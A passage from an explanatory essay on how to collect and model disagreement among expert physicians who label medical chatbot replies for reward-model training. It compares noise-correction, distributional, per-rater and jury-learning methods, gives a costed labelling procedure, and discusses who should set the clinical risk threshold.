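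true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

With 66% of marks favouring an answer, the true share is 70% if the error rate f is 0.1 and 90% if f is 0.3. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting f vary from case to case. Noisy labels alone generally can't reveal f, so the paper estimates it using a small set of clean labels, which could come from an expert audit or repeated annotation. This works well for slips. But one of the paper's examples of noise is a choice between a practical answer and an empathetic one, both of which it calls appropriate. The method assumes that one of the two is the true preference, so it would "correct" the people who chose the other, and whoever supplied the clean labels would in effect set the standard.

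### Ways to keep the disagreement

The cheapest alternative is to store each physician's mark instead of the majority verdict. Even one mark per reply can be enough for some purposes, if the physician is chosen at random. If 70% of physicians would pass a certain kind of reply, about 700 of 1,000 single marks on such replies will be passes, whereas the majority verdict would be a pass for all 1,000. Tao and colleagues found that one individual label per example was as good as the full spread of labels for adjusting a model's confidence. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore cover more replies with fewer marks each, but would need a separate sample with several marks per reply to see where physicians disagree.

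Distributional preference learning trains the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer. An answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters give 1 and half give 5, but only the second is divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed one version in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues later tested it against their own. On one dataset, the 2023 version predicted people's preferences correctly 53% of the time, compared with 66% for both a standard reward model and Zhang's version. Zhang's version also scored 0.615 at identifying pairs of answers that raters strongly disagreed about, compared with 0.458 for the standard model and 0.5 for guessing.

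That is progress, but 0.615 is still a weak alarm, and the spread preserves mistakes along with considered differences.

A model can instead have a separate output for each rater. All the raters' marks train the shared part of the model, and each rater's own marks train her output. This shows who disagrees and about what, so a developer could see that one physician is strict about disclaimers and lenient about harm. The model would record her trust in the antacid test just as accurately. This method also needs a lot of data from each person. HealthBench has about 327 marks per physician, or roughly ten for each of its 34 criteria. Lin and colleagues' attempt to imitate nine business experts individually suggests that a small model may do this badly.

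Jury learning goes further by letting the developer choose whose views count. A model learns to predict how individual raters would answer, then predicts the verdict of a jury the developer specifies. Suppose that 70% of emergency physicians and 40% of family doctors would fail the chest-pain reply. A jury of eight emergency physicians and two family doctors would cast an expected 6.4 of its ten votes against the reply, so the reply would fail. If the proportions were reversed, the expected count would drop to 4.6 and the reply would pass.

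The method's main advantage is that it makes that choice explicit. But a jury whose members all share a misconception will still vote for it, and the model may mispredict how a rater would have answered.

### A procedure for collecting expert feedback

None of these methods separates errors from legitimate disagreement, so the developer has to sort them while collecting the marks. If two physicians each mark 5,000 replies, at three minutes per reply and $100 an hour, the marks cost $50,000. The extra steps below would add about a quarter to that cost, if the invented workloads are roughly right.

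| Step | Extra hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supply missing context and clarify the criteria | 40 | $4,000 |
| Repeat 500 marks | 25 | $2,500 |
| Collect reasons for 1,000 marks | 17 | $1,700 |
| Adjudicate 212 replies | 53 | $5,300 |
| Keep surviving differences as separate labels | almost none | almost nothing |

The developer should provide enough context and clear criteria before paying for thousands of marks on unclear questions. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. If better context closed that gap completely, it would remove about three in ten of the disagreements in that comparison, though the true benefit is probably smaller.

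The developer should show graders everything the chatbot saw, but shouldn't invent facts that the user left out. Real users leave out their age and medical history, and the chatbot has to respond without them. The developer should instead tell graders which users to imagine, such as everyone who might have typed that message.

AI models can help find unclear criteria. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models an early draft of a codebook, the written rules for applying each label, and had them label 6,595 remarks by maths tutors. Two education experts then each spent about 2.8 hours labelling 120 remarks on which the models disagreed and explaining their choices. Another model used those explanations to rewrite the codebook. With the new version, the models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the draft and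 57.8% for a version the experts had spent six months refining.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the same two experts had learned a lot during those six months, and the results were tested against their own labels. How the experts were asked also made a big difference. When they edited revisions drafted by an AI model, the result was no better than 53.7%. So a developer should ask physicians to judge difficult replies and explain their judgments, instead of asking them to approve rules written by a model. The developer should also include some replies on which the models agree, since the models can all misread a criterion in the same way.

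The next step is repeats, in which the developer puts 500 previously marked replies back in the queue after a few months. If physicians match their earlier marks 90% of the time, the slip rate is about 5%, and with 500 repeats the plausible range is roughly 4% to 7%. By the formula for stable differences, two physicians who agree on 77.5% of replies would still disagree on about 16% if neither ever slipped. Repeats are the best value in the table because they measure slips most directly, but they don't show what the remaining 16% consists of.

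To do that, the developer needs the physicians' reasons. It picks 500 replies at random in advance, and both physicians explain each mark they give those replies in a sentence, which they should write while the reply is still on the screen. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, then secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Physicians grading medical advice may be more alert than online volunteers reading unfamiliar text, but a reason that cites a line of the conversation or a checkable medical fact is still much more useful than a general impression.

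At a disagreement rate of 22.5%, about 112 of those 500 replies will be disputed. Three other physicians review these and 100 of the undisputed replies, without knowing which are which. Including undisputed replies lets them catch mistakes that the graders share. If they find five mistakes among the 100, the true error rate among undisputed replies could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would reveal a serious shared problem. At least one reviewer should have different training from the graders, and any reply about a case with a confirmed diagnosis should be checked against that diagnosis.

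The developer can then treat each dispute according to its cause. It corrects slips, and if a physician had a fact wrong, it also rechecks her other marks on the same subject. If two physicians read a criterion differently, it rewrites the criterion and has the affected replies marked again. It keeps any remaining disagreements as separate labels, with the reasons attached. Some of these will still be unrecognised mistakes, so the labels should stay open to correction.

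### Who decides which standard the model follows

A deployed chatbot has to answer a user with chest pain even if physicians disagree about what to advise. Suppose that among 1,000 such users, a cautious policy sends 600 to hospital and misses one heart attack, while a relaxed policy sends 300 and misses three. Physicians and researchers have no special authority to decide whether catching one more heart attack is worth 150 extra hospital visits, since patients bear the risks of both extra visits and missed heart attacks, and the health system bears the cost.

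The company usually decides whose views count when it hires graders and writes criteria, often without noticing. If it hires mostly emergency physicians, their attitude to risk becomes the chatbot's. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing annotators the way a survey designer chooses respondents, by defining the population whose views matter, recruiting by quota and recording who the annotators are. They cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models have almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds since 2022.

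A representative panel is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the threshold. For medical advice, a named clinical lead should set it in writing, starting from national guidelines where they exist and consulting patients where they don't. The developer can then train the chatbot to that threshold and also publish its scores under the rejected standard, so that a hospital or regulator with a different view of the risk can see how far the chatbot falls short of that standard.
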